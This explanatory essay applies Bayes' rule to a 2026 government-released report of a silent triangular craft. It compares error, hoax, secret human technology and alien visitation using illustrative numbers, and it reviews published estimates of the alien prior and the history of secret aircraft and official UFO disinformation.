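# Bayesian priors and unexplained sightings: alien visitation, secret human technology and the strength of evidence

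## Bayes' rule and the rival explanations of one strange sighting

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. The rule applies naturally to reports of strange objects in the sky, because each report has several possible explanations, and some were far more believable than others before the sighting. The US government now officially calls UFOs unidentified anomalous phenomena, or UAP.

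One such report became public on 23 October 2026. According to CBS News' *New UFO files include details of strange triangular craft* (2026), federal agents in the western United States encountered a large triangular craft that year, and it shot away from a standstill without noise or exhaust. An FBI report and a memorandum from the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon office that investigates UAP, describe the encounter. The fullest published account of both documents is WRGA's *New Pentagon UFO files detail FBI agents’ sighting of silent triangular object* (2026). In the AARO version, a matte-black triangle climbed 200 to 300 feet above a ridgeline, hovered for about 20 seconds, then accelerated almost instantly and disappeared into a canyon two or three seconds later. The agents saw no engines or rotors. Through handheld thermal equipment, the surface looked evenly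 warm, without the hot spots that an engine usually produces. The agents thought the object resembled a drone and estimated its wingspan at 9 to 15 feet.

The published versions do not quite agree. The FBI put the sighting at about three seconds, while the stages AARO describes add up to more than thirty (the FBI figure may cover only the final dash). Caputo (2026), in *Mysterious "flying triangle" sighting leads new government release of UFO documents*, counts three agents, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of War Publishes Seventh Batch of UAP Records* (2026) has two agents and a third official who corroborated them. Caputo adds that the object covered about 1.5 miles in three seconds, an average of 1,800 miles per hour. The agents judged the speed only by eye, and EconoTimes notes that the AARO memorandum cites no instrument reading. Officials blacked out the month and day, but a caption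 in Anderson (2026), in *Pentagon UAP files part 7*, dates the incident to June. The same caption identifies the accompanying picture as an artist's digital recreation. Neither the FBI nor AARO has identified the object in these documents.

### The 2026 releases and AARO's conclusions

The triangle belongs to the seventh of eight batches of files that the US government published between 8 May and 20 November 2026, on President Trump's order. Anderson (2026), in *Pentagon UAP files part 8*, dates all eight and quotes the Pentagon's statement that it is preparing another. The first batch had 162 files, including old State Department cables, FBI documents and transcripts from crewed NASA flights, according to OPB's *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs* (2026). Newsday counted 72 in the third, including an account by five members of the US Army of a potato-shaped object over a Colorado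 mountain in 2022. The eighth added 43. Richardson (2026), in *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*, highlights a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings, 250 of them from July of that year. The quality of the files varies a great deal. The seventh batch also includes a 2010 investigation of a Utah ranch with a reputation for monsters, and Caputo reports that DNA testing identified a clump of hair from one suspected monster as a raccoon's.

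According to AARO's web page for the collection, *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative*, the archived materials are unresolved cases, which the government could not settle, for reasons that include a lack of data. The department reports its resolved cases separately, so the releases mostly show what investigators failed to explain.

AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, which runs to 30 May 2025, covers the cases that were explained. The office received 319 new reports and closed 370 cases, most from earlier years. All 370 turned out to be ordinary things: balloons, satellites, birds, aircraft, drones, one rocket launch and one person flying a jet pack. None pointed to a foreign breakthrough in technology. AARO archived 191 of the 319 new reports because the data were too thin to judge, and marked nine for further analysis by specialists.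 Some accounts from near sensitive sites did suggest performance beyond any known machine, but no technical data came with them. Brown (2026), in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*, summarises AARO's position as follows: it has found no verifiable evidence that any case involved extraterrestrial beings or technology, and hundreds of cases remain unresolved.

This is good evidence about what most reports are. It is weaker evidence about the unresolved cases, because AARO closes a case by matching it to something it recognises, and an alien craft would match nothing. There is still some reason to blame missing data for the unresolved cases. A new modelling tool allowed AARO's analysts to close 238 reports as sunlight flaring off satellites, which suggests that better tools would resolve more. But those reports were of lights in the sky, and satellite flares would not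 explain a sighting of an object dropping into a canyon.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior probability of a hypothesis, or its prior, is the probability someone gives it before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is the probability they give it afterward. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

It is easy to mistake a likelihood for a posterior. An account like the agents' might be fairly probable if an alien craft really had flown over that ridge, but an alien craft could still be improbable given the account.

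The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival or rivals, so a hypothesis with probability 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4 relative to all its rivals combined. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true.

Now write R for the agents' report, and A and B for two explanations of it. P(A | R) means the probability of A given R. Bayes' rule for each explanation is:

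P(A | R) = P(A) × P(R | A) / P(R)

P(B | R) = P(B) × P(R | B) / P(R)

P(R) is the probability of getting such a report at all, whatever the cause. Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes it:

P(A | R) / P(B | R) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(R | A) / P(R | B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor. If the prior odds of A to B are 1 to 100, and the report is 20 times as probable under A as under B, then the posterior odds are 1 to 5.

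Here R is the undisputed fact that the agents gave this account. The claim that a solid object crossed 1.5 miles in three seconds is an inference from the account, and including it in R would rule out a mistake by the agents before any probabilities were calculated.

### Five explanations and a table of invented numbers

Five explanations compete for the triangle:

- Error: the agents misperceived, mismeasured or misremembered an ordinary object or event. It could have been a commercial drone that was smaller, nearer and slower than they thought.
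- Hoax: somebody set out to deceive. Either the witnesses made the story up or someone else staged it for them.
- Secret human craft: a real human craft caused the sighting, and its owners keep its existence or its abilities secret.
- Unknown natural cause: the agents saw a real natural process that science has not yet described.
- Aliens: the object was a craft or probe of non-human intelligent origin.

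The last of these applies the alien-visitation hypothesis to a single case. Under that hypothesis, craft or probes made by a non-human intelligence are now near Earth and cause at least some sightings, which is a stronger claim than that aliens exist somewhere. The claim that they caused this particular sighting is stronger still, because even if aliens were visiting, most odd things in the sky could be balloons.

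The calculation requires the five explanations to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. Each mixed case therefore has to be assigned to one explanation. For example, a secret drone whose speed the agents overestimated counts here as a secret craft.

The numbers in the table illustrate how the rule works and were not estimated from data. Each prior is the probability of an explanation for a sighting of this broad kind, before anyone reads the details. Each likelihood is the probability that an explanation, if true, would lead to an account like this one.

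| Explanation | Prior (illustrative) | Likelihood of the report (illustrative) | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.9489 | 0.001 | 0.0009489 | about 54% |
| Hoax | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | about 11% |
| Secret human craft | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | about 34% |
| Unknown natural cause | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | about 0.06% |
| Aliens | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | about 0.6% |
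| Total | 1 | | 0.0017599 | 100% |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by the total of the products.

The likelihoods are invented, but there are reasons for each. Error gets only 0.001 because mistakes rarely produce a report of a structured, hovering triangle with a thermal reading and a third witness. Most lead to more ordinary reports. Among the reports in AARO's annual figures that described a shape, 40% were of round objects and 33% were of lights. A secret craft gets 0.02 because a quiet, dark, drone-like machine near a secure government site is roughly what one might expect, though its operators would presumably try not to fly it in front of federal agents. The 0.1 for aliens is generous. Nobody knows what an alien craft would look like or how it would fly, so the alien hypothesis could fit almost any odd account, and its probability has to be spread over all of them.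 With an illustrative 0.01 instead, the posterior for aliens would drop to about 0.06%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers of sightings. If ten million sightings were divided according to the illustrative priors, 9,489,000 would be errors, and one in a thousand of those would lead to an account like the agents', making 9,489 accounts. The 200,000 hoaxes would produce 2,000 such accounts, the 300,000 secret craft 6,000, and the 10,000 unknown natural events ten. One in ten of the 1,000 alien craft would lead to such an account, adding 100. With no other information, the chance that any one of these 17,599 accounts came from an alien craft is therefore 100 in 17,599, the 0.6% shown in the table.

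In these illustrative figures, the agents' account is strong evidence for aliens by most standards, raising the odds 57-fold, from 1:9,999 to about 1:175. But the probability of a secret craft rises most in percentage points, from 3% to 34%. Error falls from 95% to 54% but is still the most probable explanation. Unknown natural causes become less probable, because they account for this report less well than the other explanations do on average.

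### Which number keeps aliens improbable

The prior keeps the posterior for aliens low. The illustrative likelihood for aliens is already the highest in its column, and increasing it would raise the posterior only a little. Even if it were 1, the maximum, so that an alien craft would be certain to lead to this very account, the posterior would reach only about 5.4% with the other numbers unchanged.

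In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the report would need a Bayes factor of 9,999 to make aliens as probable as all the other explanations together, because the illustrative prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Its Bayes factor is 57. This is the likelihood under the alien explanation, 0.1, divided by the average likelihood under the four rivals, about 0.00175. That average is weighted by the rivals' priors, so the Bayes factor depends partly on them. If all five explanations had started with an illustrative prior of 0.2 each, the same likelihoods would have put the probability of aliens at about 76%. Believers and sceptics who disagree about a report like this one therefore disagree mostly about the alien prior.

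### Only the ratios of likelihoods matter

A low likelihood counts against an explanation only when some rival has a higher one, so the likelihood of one in a thousand in the row for error does not by itself rule out a mistake by trained agents. Any detailed account is improbable under every explanation. The chance that these particular people would describe this ridge, this colour and a hover of about 20 seconds is tiny whether they saw a drone or a spaceship. If counting all such details made every illustrative likelihood in the table a million times smaller, each product and the total would also shrink a millionfold. The posteriors would not change, and the posterior for error would still be 54%.

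The same goes for each odd feature of the account taken by itself. Silence favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. In *Unresolved Case Analysis Update Western United States Event*, which covers a different western sighting, from October 2023, AARO concluded that without a measured distance it could not tell whether the objects were silent or the sound had faded on the way. If the sound of the triangle faded too, silence is about as probable for a commercial drone as for anything else, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The evenly warm surface may be no stronger as evidence. At long range a handheld viewer could blur a warm motor into the rest of the airframe, and there is no measured distance here to rule that out.

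Other features do separate the explanations. The third official's account makes a hoax by the agents less probable, but it is much weaker evidence against a misjudgement that several people could share. The reported silence and speed count against a human craft that flew as described, secret or not, because an ordinary aircraft at 1,800 miles per hour is well past the speed of sound and should make a sonic boom. Misjudgement could explain the silence. If the agents overestimated the distance fivefold, the object was moving at 360 miles per hour, too slowly to make a boom.

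### Beating every rival singly

The odds form also works on pairs of explanations. Setting aliens against each rival in turn, with the same illustrative numbers, gives this:

| Aliens against | Prior odds (illustrative) | Bayes factor (illustrative) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 to 9,489 | 100 | about 1 to 95 |
| Hoax | 1 to 200 | 10 | 1 to 20 |
| Secret human craft | 1 to 300 | 5 | 1 to 60 |
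| Unknown natural cause | 1 to 10 | 100 | 10 to 1 |

Every Bayes factor in the table is above 1, so the agents' account favours aliens over each of the four rivals, by a factor of 100 in two cases. On these illustrative figures, a believer is right to say that an alien craft would explain the account better than a mistake, a hoax or a secret drone would. That shifts the odds towards aliens, but the final odds also depend on the prior odds, and in three of the four pairs the prior odds against aliens were too long for the account to overcome. Aliens do come out ahead of an unknown natural cause, which was only ten times as probable to begin with.

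To be more likely than not, alien visitation must also be more probable than all its rivals combined. On the illustrative figures, the rivals are about 95, 20, 60 and 0.1 times as probable as aliens after the report, so the combined odds against aliens are about 175 to 1. An explanation can be more probable than each of its rivals and still be less likely than not, if there are enough close rivals.

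For the same reason, ruling out one rival raises the probability of aliens less than it might seem. Caputo writes that the triangle counts as a UAP because neither the United States nor its adversaries has the technology to build it. Caputo gives no source for this, and AARO's definition requires only that the cause cannot be attributed to known actors and that observers or sensors do not readily understand its behaviour. If Caputo is right, the secret craft drops out of the illustrative table, and the four remaining explanations share its 34% in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Error rises to about 82%, hoax to about 17%, and aliens from 0.6% to 0.9%.

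## How probable is alien visitation before any sighting?

The illustrative table gave aliens a prior of 0.0001, and the agents' account cannot show whether that figure is sensible. Support for it has to come from what people know about planets and life, and from guesses about how a much older civilisation would behave. Arguments on the subject often run together three propositions:

- Aliens exist somewhere in the universe.
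- Aliens, or machines they built, are near Earth now.
- Aliens near Earth behave as sighting reports describe: they show themselves now and then, but never plainly.

Each proposition includes the one above it, so it cannot be more probable than that one. Only the last would help explain a black triangle over a canyon. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, distinguished between them, granting "a high prior of aliens being somewhere in the universe" while remaining "extremely unimpressed" with the evidence from UFOs.

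Even the last proposition is weaker than the claim in the illustrative table, that aliens caused one particular sighting. Suppose, again for illustration, that the proposition has a probability of 0.0001 and that, if it is true, aliens cause one in a hundred sightings broadly like the triangle. The prior that aliens caused any one such sighting is then one in a million. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the posterior for aliens falls from 0.6% to about 0.006%.

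### From existence to visitation

In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Lacki (2016) puts the probability that aliens exist in the observable universe at 18%. Lacki estimates that this region, whose light has had time to reach Earth, contains about 5 × 10^20 rocky planets. Astronomers know that number to within about a factor of ten. Nobody knows the chance that intelligence arises on any one of those planets, which could be 1 in 100 or less than 1 in 10^100.

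To spread belief over such a range, Lacki starts from the conditions that a planet must meet. If there are N independent conditions and each holds half the time, the chance of intelligence is 1 in 2^N. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten conditions and about 1 in 10^30 for a hundred. Since nobody knows N even roughly, Lacki gives equal weight to each tenfold step in it: one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on. The steps have to stop somewhere. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which allows about e^(4 billion) different genomes of that length, and Lacki takes one in that number as the worst possible chance. The probability that others exist is then roughly the share of the scale on which intelligence is common enough to have arisen on at least one other planet:

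P(others exist) ≈ ln(1 + ln n) / ln(1 + S)

Here n is the number of planets, S is 4 billion and ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is 3.9 and the denominator is 22.1, which gives 18%.

The number of planets hardly matters because of the double logarithm. Counting every comet as a possible home for life multiplies n almost a trillionfold but raises the answer only to 20%. The stopping point matters more. Lacki's answer ranges from 1.4% to 47% with other stopping points and other counts of possible homes, so the 18% depends more on a choice about how to spread probability over unknown values than on astronomy.

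On the same prior, if others have arisen at all, there is about an 84% chance that some arose in the Milky Way, which makes the overall chance about 15%. They would still have to survive or leave working machines behind, travel to the Sun, stay there, and be seen by people. If each of those four steps has an illustrative 1 in 10 chance, the 15% falls to about 1 in 67,000.

*Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens* (Vinding, 2023) gives a higher estimate. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, assigns a 10% prior to the existence of at least one civilisation that could have reached Earth by now, and a 10% chance that such a civilisation would be here, which gives a 1% prior for aliens near Earth. To check the second figure, he asks how likely humanity would be to keep probes around another planet with life if it had the means, and considers roughly 10% reasonable.

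Vinding's first figure has to be consistent with the fact that astronomers see no sign of aliens. He points out that light from distant galaxies is old. If there were one advanced civilisation in every sphere 300 million light-years in radius, travellers from another galaxy could already be here, while the light now arriving from most of the others would have left before they built anything. He also estimates that some 20 trillion habitable planets lie within that radius. This gives his figure limited support, because the chance of a civilisation arising on any one planet is so uncertain, and Lacki's calculation shows that extra planets help little in that case.

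Vinding then considers how aliens near Earth might behave, giving 10% to complete silence, 30% to occasional visibility and 60% to a presence that nobody could miss. On his figures, the probability that aliens are here and occasionally visible is therefore 0.3% before anyone reports a sighting.

### Hanson's four factors

Hanson estimated the same thing by a different route in June 2021, on Overcoming Bias. Two civilisations with independent origins would probably arise millions of years apart or more, so any visitors have had ample time to spread through the galaxy and remake it. The galaxy looks untouched. Hanson therefore needs aliens who are near, old and unwilling to expand, and he thinks the likeliest candidates are "panspermia siblings". Panspermia is the idea that life travels between worlds, for instance inside rocks. Four things have to be true:

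1. Life began on some rare planet, which Hanson calls Eden, and reached Earth by way of the cluster of young stars in which the Sun formed. Rocks must pass between star systems often enough for this to happen.
2. A planet around one of those sibling stars produced a long-lived advanced civilisation long before now. This requires that life had already got through most of the hard steps towards intelligence on Eden.
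3. That civilisation stops itself from expanding, wants to stop its siblings from expanding too, and long ago travelled here to wait. Strong central governments would make this more likely.
4. While it waits, it causes or allows encounters like those in UFO reports, without hiding completely or announcing itself.

Hanson gives each of these four a chance of at least 10%, assuming the ones before it. Multiplying them gives a prior of at least 1 in 10,000 that aliens cause the hardest-to-explain cases, relative to error, hoax and secret human organisations. The illustrative alien prior for the triangle is also 1 in 10,000, but it applies to one sighting.

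The four factors describe only one route to Earth, and any other route would raise the total probability. But the product is only as reliable as its least well-supported minimum. Someone who put each factor at 1% or less would get at most 1 in 100 million. The last two factors are especially uncertain because, unlike the first two, which fall within astronomy and biology, they are guesses about the politics and habits of unknown beings.

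Sandberg (2021), in *UFOs*, starts from the same quiet sky and puts alien visits at about one in a billion. Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher, thinks intelligent life is very rare per planet, and that any that existed would probably have spread on a cosmic scale. He considers the fact that "we haven't been paved over already" important evidence. This objection applies to Hanson's third factor, which requires a 10% chance that every part of a civilisation held back for millions of years. Hanson himself says in Overcoming Bias' *Explaining all the weird UFO aliens* that a tiny fraction of it could have colonised the galaxy in a tiny fraction of that time.

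Hanson also argues that a prior of 1 in 10,000 is high by courtroom standards. The prior probability that one given person tries to murder another in a given hour is below one in a trillion, yet juries accept testimony that it happened. But that prior is so small mostly because the accusation specifies the attacker, the victim and the hour. An honest mistake would rarely produce that exact combination, so the testimony has a very large Bayes factor. Mistaken reports of odd things in the sky are common, so a report of one has a much smaller Bayes factor.

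### What follows from not knowing their motives

Most of the criticism of Hanson's estimate concerned the fourth factor, because readers could not think of a goal that half-hiding would serve. In a note added to the Overcoming Bias post on 10 June, Hanson replied that human societies do things that seem to harm them, such as fighting wars or ceasing to have children, and that much individual behaviour looks pointless until one considers what it signals to others. He argued that people who have trouble explaining each other should not be confident about the detailed behaviour of an alien civilisation, so 1 in 10 seemed reasonable to him.

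Another reader answered that ignorance should instead lower the probability of half-hiding. Having no idea moves a probability towards 50% when a question has two possible answers, but half-hiding is one of a huge number of things that aliens might do. If nobody knows which they would choose, each gets a very small probability. With an illustrative thousand equally probable plans, the fourth factor would drop to 1 in 1,000 and Hanson's total to one in a million. On this view, only actions that suit a wide range of goals deserve a decent probability, and arranging a few suggestive but inconclusive encounters is not one of them.

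The reader has the stronger argument here, but the size of the correction depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who lists a thousand detailed plans may find that hundreds involve occasional visibility, whether once a century or every month, by accident or on purpose. Vinding uses three broad categories and gives occasional visibility 30%. We can't tell which division is better by counting possibilities. It would help to have a reason why partial hiding serves many goals, or an explanation of how it could happen without anyone intending it.

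Hanson's later post explains this behaviour by supposing that the visitors enforce a rule against colonisation and are here because humans might break it. They could have destroyed or conquered humanity and have not, so presumably they would rather persuade. Social animals tend to defer to those of higher status, and humans domesticated other species by taking the top place in their hierarchies. On this account, the visitors stay around looking peaceful and impressive, and reveal nothing else that people might hate. This makes their behaviour less arbitrary, but it assumes that they are reluctant to use force, that status works between species, and that glimpses are a good way to earn it. Each added assumption lowers the probability of the whole explanation.

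Commenters on Overcoming Bias challenged the last of these. One pointed out that a mothership over New York, or an asteroid pushed towards Earth and then deflected, would impress people far more. Another dropped the motive and imagined an old survey probe, out of its makers' control, that people notice because it was built without stealth. This story is easier to believe, but its probe eventually crashes in front of the locals, and nobody has produced such wreckage on Earth.

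Sandberg argues that if visitors are so stealthy that the evidence looks the same as it would without them, the evidence no longer favours them. Assuming that visitors hide well can keep the lack of good evidence from counting against them, but it also brings the Bayes factor of each blurry report closer to 1.

### Yudkowsky's case that visitors would be hidden or obvious

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, thinks half-hiding deserves almost no probability. A blog post of 9 August 2023, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens*, reproduces his statement, which mentions that he has bet against UFOs at 150 to 1. He argues that known physics allows robots a micron across and far tougher than bacteria, so a civilisation that had crossed interstellar space could watch whatever it wanted on Earth without large visible vehicles. He also expects such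 a civilisation to have become superintelligent long ago.

Yudkowsky then considers what the visitors might want. If they wanted to stay hidden, they would succeed. If they wanted to help humanity openly, people would not still be dying of cancer. If they wanted neither to hide nor to help, they would already have taken the Solar System apart for its matter and energy. Federal agents would not glimpse a triangle over a ridge in any of these cases. Yudkowsky admits he is very uncertain about alien psychology, but thinks occasional flights in large craft would be the best way to achieve very few goals. Visitors who wanted status, as in Hanson's story, could get it in much better ways than through disreputable rumours.

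This argument does not depend on counting plans, so it is harder to dismiss than the reader's objection to Hanson. Physics puts a lower limit on what advanced visitors could do, even if they could have any motive.

In a point-by-point reply, Vinding argues that larger objects might hold more computing power or manoeuvre better, and that there is no reason to assume these gains stop just below the size people would notice. He also denies that the three motives cover every case. Visitors might generally hide but accept being seen when something mattered more to them, such as preventing a nuclear war. He thinks a rule of never being seen under any circumstances would, if anything, be stranger. Visitors might also provoke people now and then to test their reactions, as biologists do with animals, or slowly accustom them to a non-human presence, as researchers do with wild primates. And they might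 have left the Solar System intact to avoid attracting other civilisations' attention, or because a small civilisation is easier to hold together than a large one.

Vinding considers study the most plausible motive. If civilisations are rare, each one is a valuable specimen, and knowing how they develop could help an expanding civilisation prepare for the others it will eventually meet. Researchers who want an undistorted result try not to disturb their subject, so he estimates a probability of about 75% that visitors with this motive would show no clear presence. He attributes occasional sightings to side effects or deliberate experiments. But visitors who wanted to study us without disturbing us would be more likely to hide completely than to allow glimpses, and Yudkowsky's tiny robots would be ideal for this kind of study. Vinding does not claim that any one of these motives deserves a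 high prior. He does establish that Yudkowsky's three cases leave out some possibilities, but it is still unclear how much probability those possibilities deserve.

### Conditioning on human existence

Vinding's most interesting reply is that aliens who would have dismantled the Solar System may well be the most common kind, but humans would not be here if they had come. Estimates of how aliens near Earth would behave should therefore exclude them, which makes each remaining kind, including those that stay half-hidden, more probable.

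For illustration, suppose that aliens arrive in 100 of 10,000 possible histories of the Solar System. In 90 of those they harvest everything, so there are no people. In nine they hide completely, and in one they half-hide. Half-hiding is then the outcome of one arrival in 100, but of one in ten arrivals in histories that contain people. On these figures, Yudkowsky's argument about what most aliens would do is considerably weaker.

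The half-hidden aliens are hardly more probable overall, though, since they appear in one history in 10,000 before the removal and one in 9,910 after it. Human existence makes half-hiding ten times as probable among the remaining visitors, but it also makes visitors about ten times less probable, so the two changes nearly cancel. (This assumes that people were equally likely to evolve in all the remaining histories.) The argument therefore helps only those whose prior for aliens near Earth already excludes the harvesters. Vinding's 30% for occasional visibility is explicitly conditional on people being here, so his 1% has to be read the same way before the two can be multiplied.

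### Hanson's polls and the spread of estimates

Hanson also ran six Twitter polls in June 2021 on the priors and likelihoods of error, hoax, secret human organisations and aliens, and said the resulting estimates seemed "crazy wrong" to him. His undated Overcoming Bias post *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending*, online by May 2026, gives a median estimate of about 1.3 in 100,000, from a curve fitted to respondents' answers. Hanson put his own figure above 1%, at least 770 times the median, which placed him in the top fifth of respondents.

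Respondents to the later poll estimated the chance that at least one sighting in the past century was of something truly incredible that did not come from a human power of the time, which would include time travellers or an unknown civilisation in the deep ocean as well as aliens. They presumably took account of what they already knew about sightings, so their answers are closer to posteriors than priors. The median respondent therefore gave a lower probability after the evidence than Hanson's minimum before it. A poll of people who follow Hanson on social media is weak evidence about aliens, but it shows how much people who have thought about the question can disagree.

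| Source | Proposition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lacki | Aliens exist in the observable universe | 18% (range 1.4% to 47%) |
| Vinding | Aliens are near Earth | about 1 in 100 |
| Vinding | Aliens are near Earth and occasionally visible | about 1 in 330 |
| Hanson, 2021 | Aliens cause the hardest-to-explain sightings | at least 1 in 10,000 |
| Hanson's later poll | A sighting was truly incredible and not of human origin | about 1 in 77,000 |
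| Hanson, later post | The same | more than 1 in 100 |
| Sandberg | Aliens visit Earth | about 1 in a billion |

### One number for many orders of magnitude

Sandberg warns that his estimate of one in a billion rests on debatable arguments that could be wrong. On 25 July 2023, in a discussion of Vinding's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal called it absurd to give a single number. The estimate depends on how many planets are habitable, how often life and then civilisation arise, how long civilisations last, how fast they travel, and whether they would choose to hide and spy. Only the first of these has anything like a concrete answer. Titotal thought it would be more reasonable to state a range, such as between 1 in a quadrillion and 1 in 2.

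The uncertainty about the early steps may be even wider. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a post about a paper he co-wrote, Sandberg estimates that it spans 100 orders of magnitude or more for the emergence of life and intelligence, compared with seven for the lifespan of civilisations.

Vinding replied the next day that 1% was only the number he would give if he had to give one. He wrote that such numbers allow rough calculations but should not dictate anyone's thinking. Bayes' rule does need a single prior, which one can always get by averaging over a range. If belief is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between titotal's two limits, the average is about 1.5%, slightly above Vinding's figure. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 45 million.

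Nearly all of that average comes from the top of the range. If the upper limit were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2, the average would fall to about 1 in 28,000. Two people can therefore both say 1% for different reasons. One may think each step is moderately likely, while the other thinks visitors are almost certainly impossible in practice but allows a small chance that life is common and travel easy. A report like the agents' should change their estimates equally, but the discovery of microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth should change the second person's much more.

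Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, asked a related question, whether finding alien life should lower the estimated chance that a civilisation like humanity's goes on to become visible across the universe. The discovery lowered the estimate when they treated the chances of life, intelligence and expansion as independent, but raised it when they assumed that the three chances rise and fall together. Scientists can usually hope that independent evidence will support their prior or that enough data will outweigh it. Verendel and Häggström had neither, and called all conclusions from their posteriors highly tentative.

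## How probable is secret human technology, and which sightings can it explain?

Estimates of the alien prior rest on arguments about planets and motives because there are no confirmed cases to count. AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) reviewed official US investigations since 1945 and found none that had confirmed extraterrestrial technology. The secret-technology hypothesis has precedents, because governments have flown secret aircraft and people have reported some of them as UFOs. Researchers dispute how often this happened and how strange the aircraft were.

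### The U-2 and half of all UFO reports

The best-known example is the U-2, a spy plane that the CIA was testing by August 1955. It flew at 60,000 feet, while most airliners flew between 10,000 and 20,000. According to the CIA's history of the plane, reprinted in part in Naval History and Heritage Command's *U-2s, UFOs, and Project Blue Book*, an airliner at 20,000 feet could be in darkness in the early evening while a U-2 far above it was still in sunlight. The U-2's silver wings then looked like a fiery object to the airliner's pilots, who did not expect an aircraft at that height. Investigators at Project Blue Book, which collected UFO reports for the Air Force from 1952 to 1969, asked the CIA to check reports against its flight logs. When a report matched a flight, they could not reveal it, so they blamed natural phenomena such as ice crystals.

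Haines (1997), in *A Die-Hard Issue*, a study published by the CIA, wrote that reconnaissance flights accounted for over half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. Most of the flights were by the U-2, and the rest were by its much faster successor, developed under the OXCART programme. Haines took the figure from later estimates by CIA officials who had worked on the two projects, not from a count of cases. The CIA's history of the U-2 makes the same claim, and AARO repeated it in 2024, citing the CIA. Together, these three documents are hardly better evidence than one of them alone, because all three depend on the CIA.

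Sceptics and believers both reject the figure. David, in *CIA About UFOs of the 1950s and '60s*, quotes Bruce Maccabee, a UFO proponent who analysed the sighting statistics and called the claim "preposterous". Robert Sheaffer, a sceptic, wrote on his blog Bad UFOs (2015) that the Blue Book files are public and that the times and places of UFO reports do not correlate with U-2 flights at all. The Debrief's *The Pentagon's New UAP Report is Seriously Flawed*, on AARO's 2024 review, points out that "more than half" would mean over 5,000 of the roughly 10,000 reports then on file, and that AARO cites no dated example. The Debrief knows of two possible cases, and no flight record confirms either.

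The lack of U-2 cases in the files is weaker evidence than it seems. If investigators disguised these sightings as ice crystals, the files would look much the same however many there were. But investigators had less reason to disguise a report's date and place, so Sheaffer's comparison is a better test. The official accounts have no case-by-case tally to compare with it. The CIA's history also wrongly says that U-2 sightings led to the creation of Blue Book, which began three years before the plane flew. I doubt that officials who got this wrong remembered the proportion of sightings accurately.

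Some pilots probably reported U-2s as UFOs, but nobody has shown how many. The table's illustrative prior of 3% for a secret human craft would correspond to 300 reports in 10,000, between The Debrief's figure of two and the CIA's 5,000.

### Roswell and the 2024 review

In 1947 debris turned up near Roswell, New Mexico, and UFO enthusiasts later claimed that the government had recovered a crashed saucer and several alien bodies. According to Haines, the Air Force concluded in 1994 that the debris probably came from Project Mogul, a top-secret programme that sent up balloons with sensors to listen for Soviet nuclear tests. AARO accepts this explanation, but The Debrief disputes it, citing project scientists' records that the launch supposed to have left the debris, on 4 June 1947, was cancelled. It says the team used the equipment for a later flight and recovered it.

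If The Debrief is right, the Air Force identified the wrong balloon. That would make the alien explanation only a little more probable, because the other explanations, including other balloons, would become more probable too.

AARO's review lists more than two dozen other programmes that AARO thinks probably led to UFO reports. One was the Avrocar, a disc-shaped experimental aircraft of the 1950s, although it never rose more than a few feet off the ground. Another was the Dark Star, a stealth drone of the 1990s that observers compared to a flying saucer with long wings. AARO adds that some military drones looked triangular and could loiter, which makes them relevant to the agents' sighting.

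The Debrief fairly objects that AARO gives no dated sighting for any programme on the list, and that the list includes the Apollo missions, which were on live television. A saucer-shaped aircraft would probably lead to saucer reports if people saw it, but its shape does not show that anyone did. AARO's better evidence comes from individual reports matched to real events, and the U-2 claim has no such matches. For example, one man told AARO's investigators that he had watched a test of alien technology at a government site, and they found a real test that closely matched his account in time, place and description.

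AARO attributes most early sightings to ordinary objects and only some to new technology. It also suggests that new technology produced the spike in reports from 1952 to 1957. The U-2 cannot have started that spike. Press coverage is another possible cause, since AARO reports that investigators in the early 1950s noticed that sightings tended to follow UFO stories.

### UFO stories as cover

Officials have also deliberately encouraged belief in aliens. *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (Schectman and Viswanatha, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada. The Air Force was developing stealth fighters at the site and preferred that anyone who glimpsed one think of aliens. The colonel, by then retired, admitted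 this to AARO's investigators in 2023.

The same investigators learned that for decades, briefers had shown new commanders of some highly classified Air Force programmes a picture of a supposed antigravity craft. The briefers told them that they were joining "Yankee Blue", an effort to copy its technology, and must never speak of it. The story was fake, but many of the commanders never found out. One official estimated that hundreds of people had been deceived. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that AARO had found fake classified material about extraterrestrials. She said the 2024 review left it out because the investigation was unfinished, and promised the findings in a second volume. The Journal found that the Air Force had also pushed for omissions.

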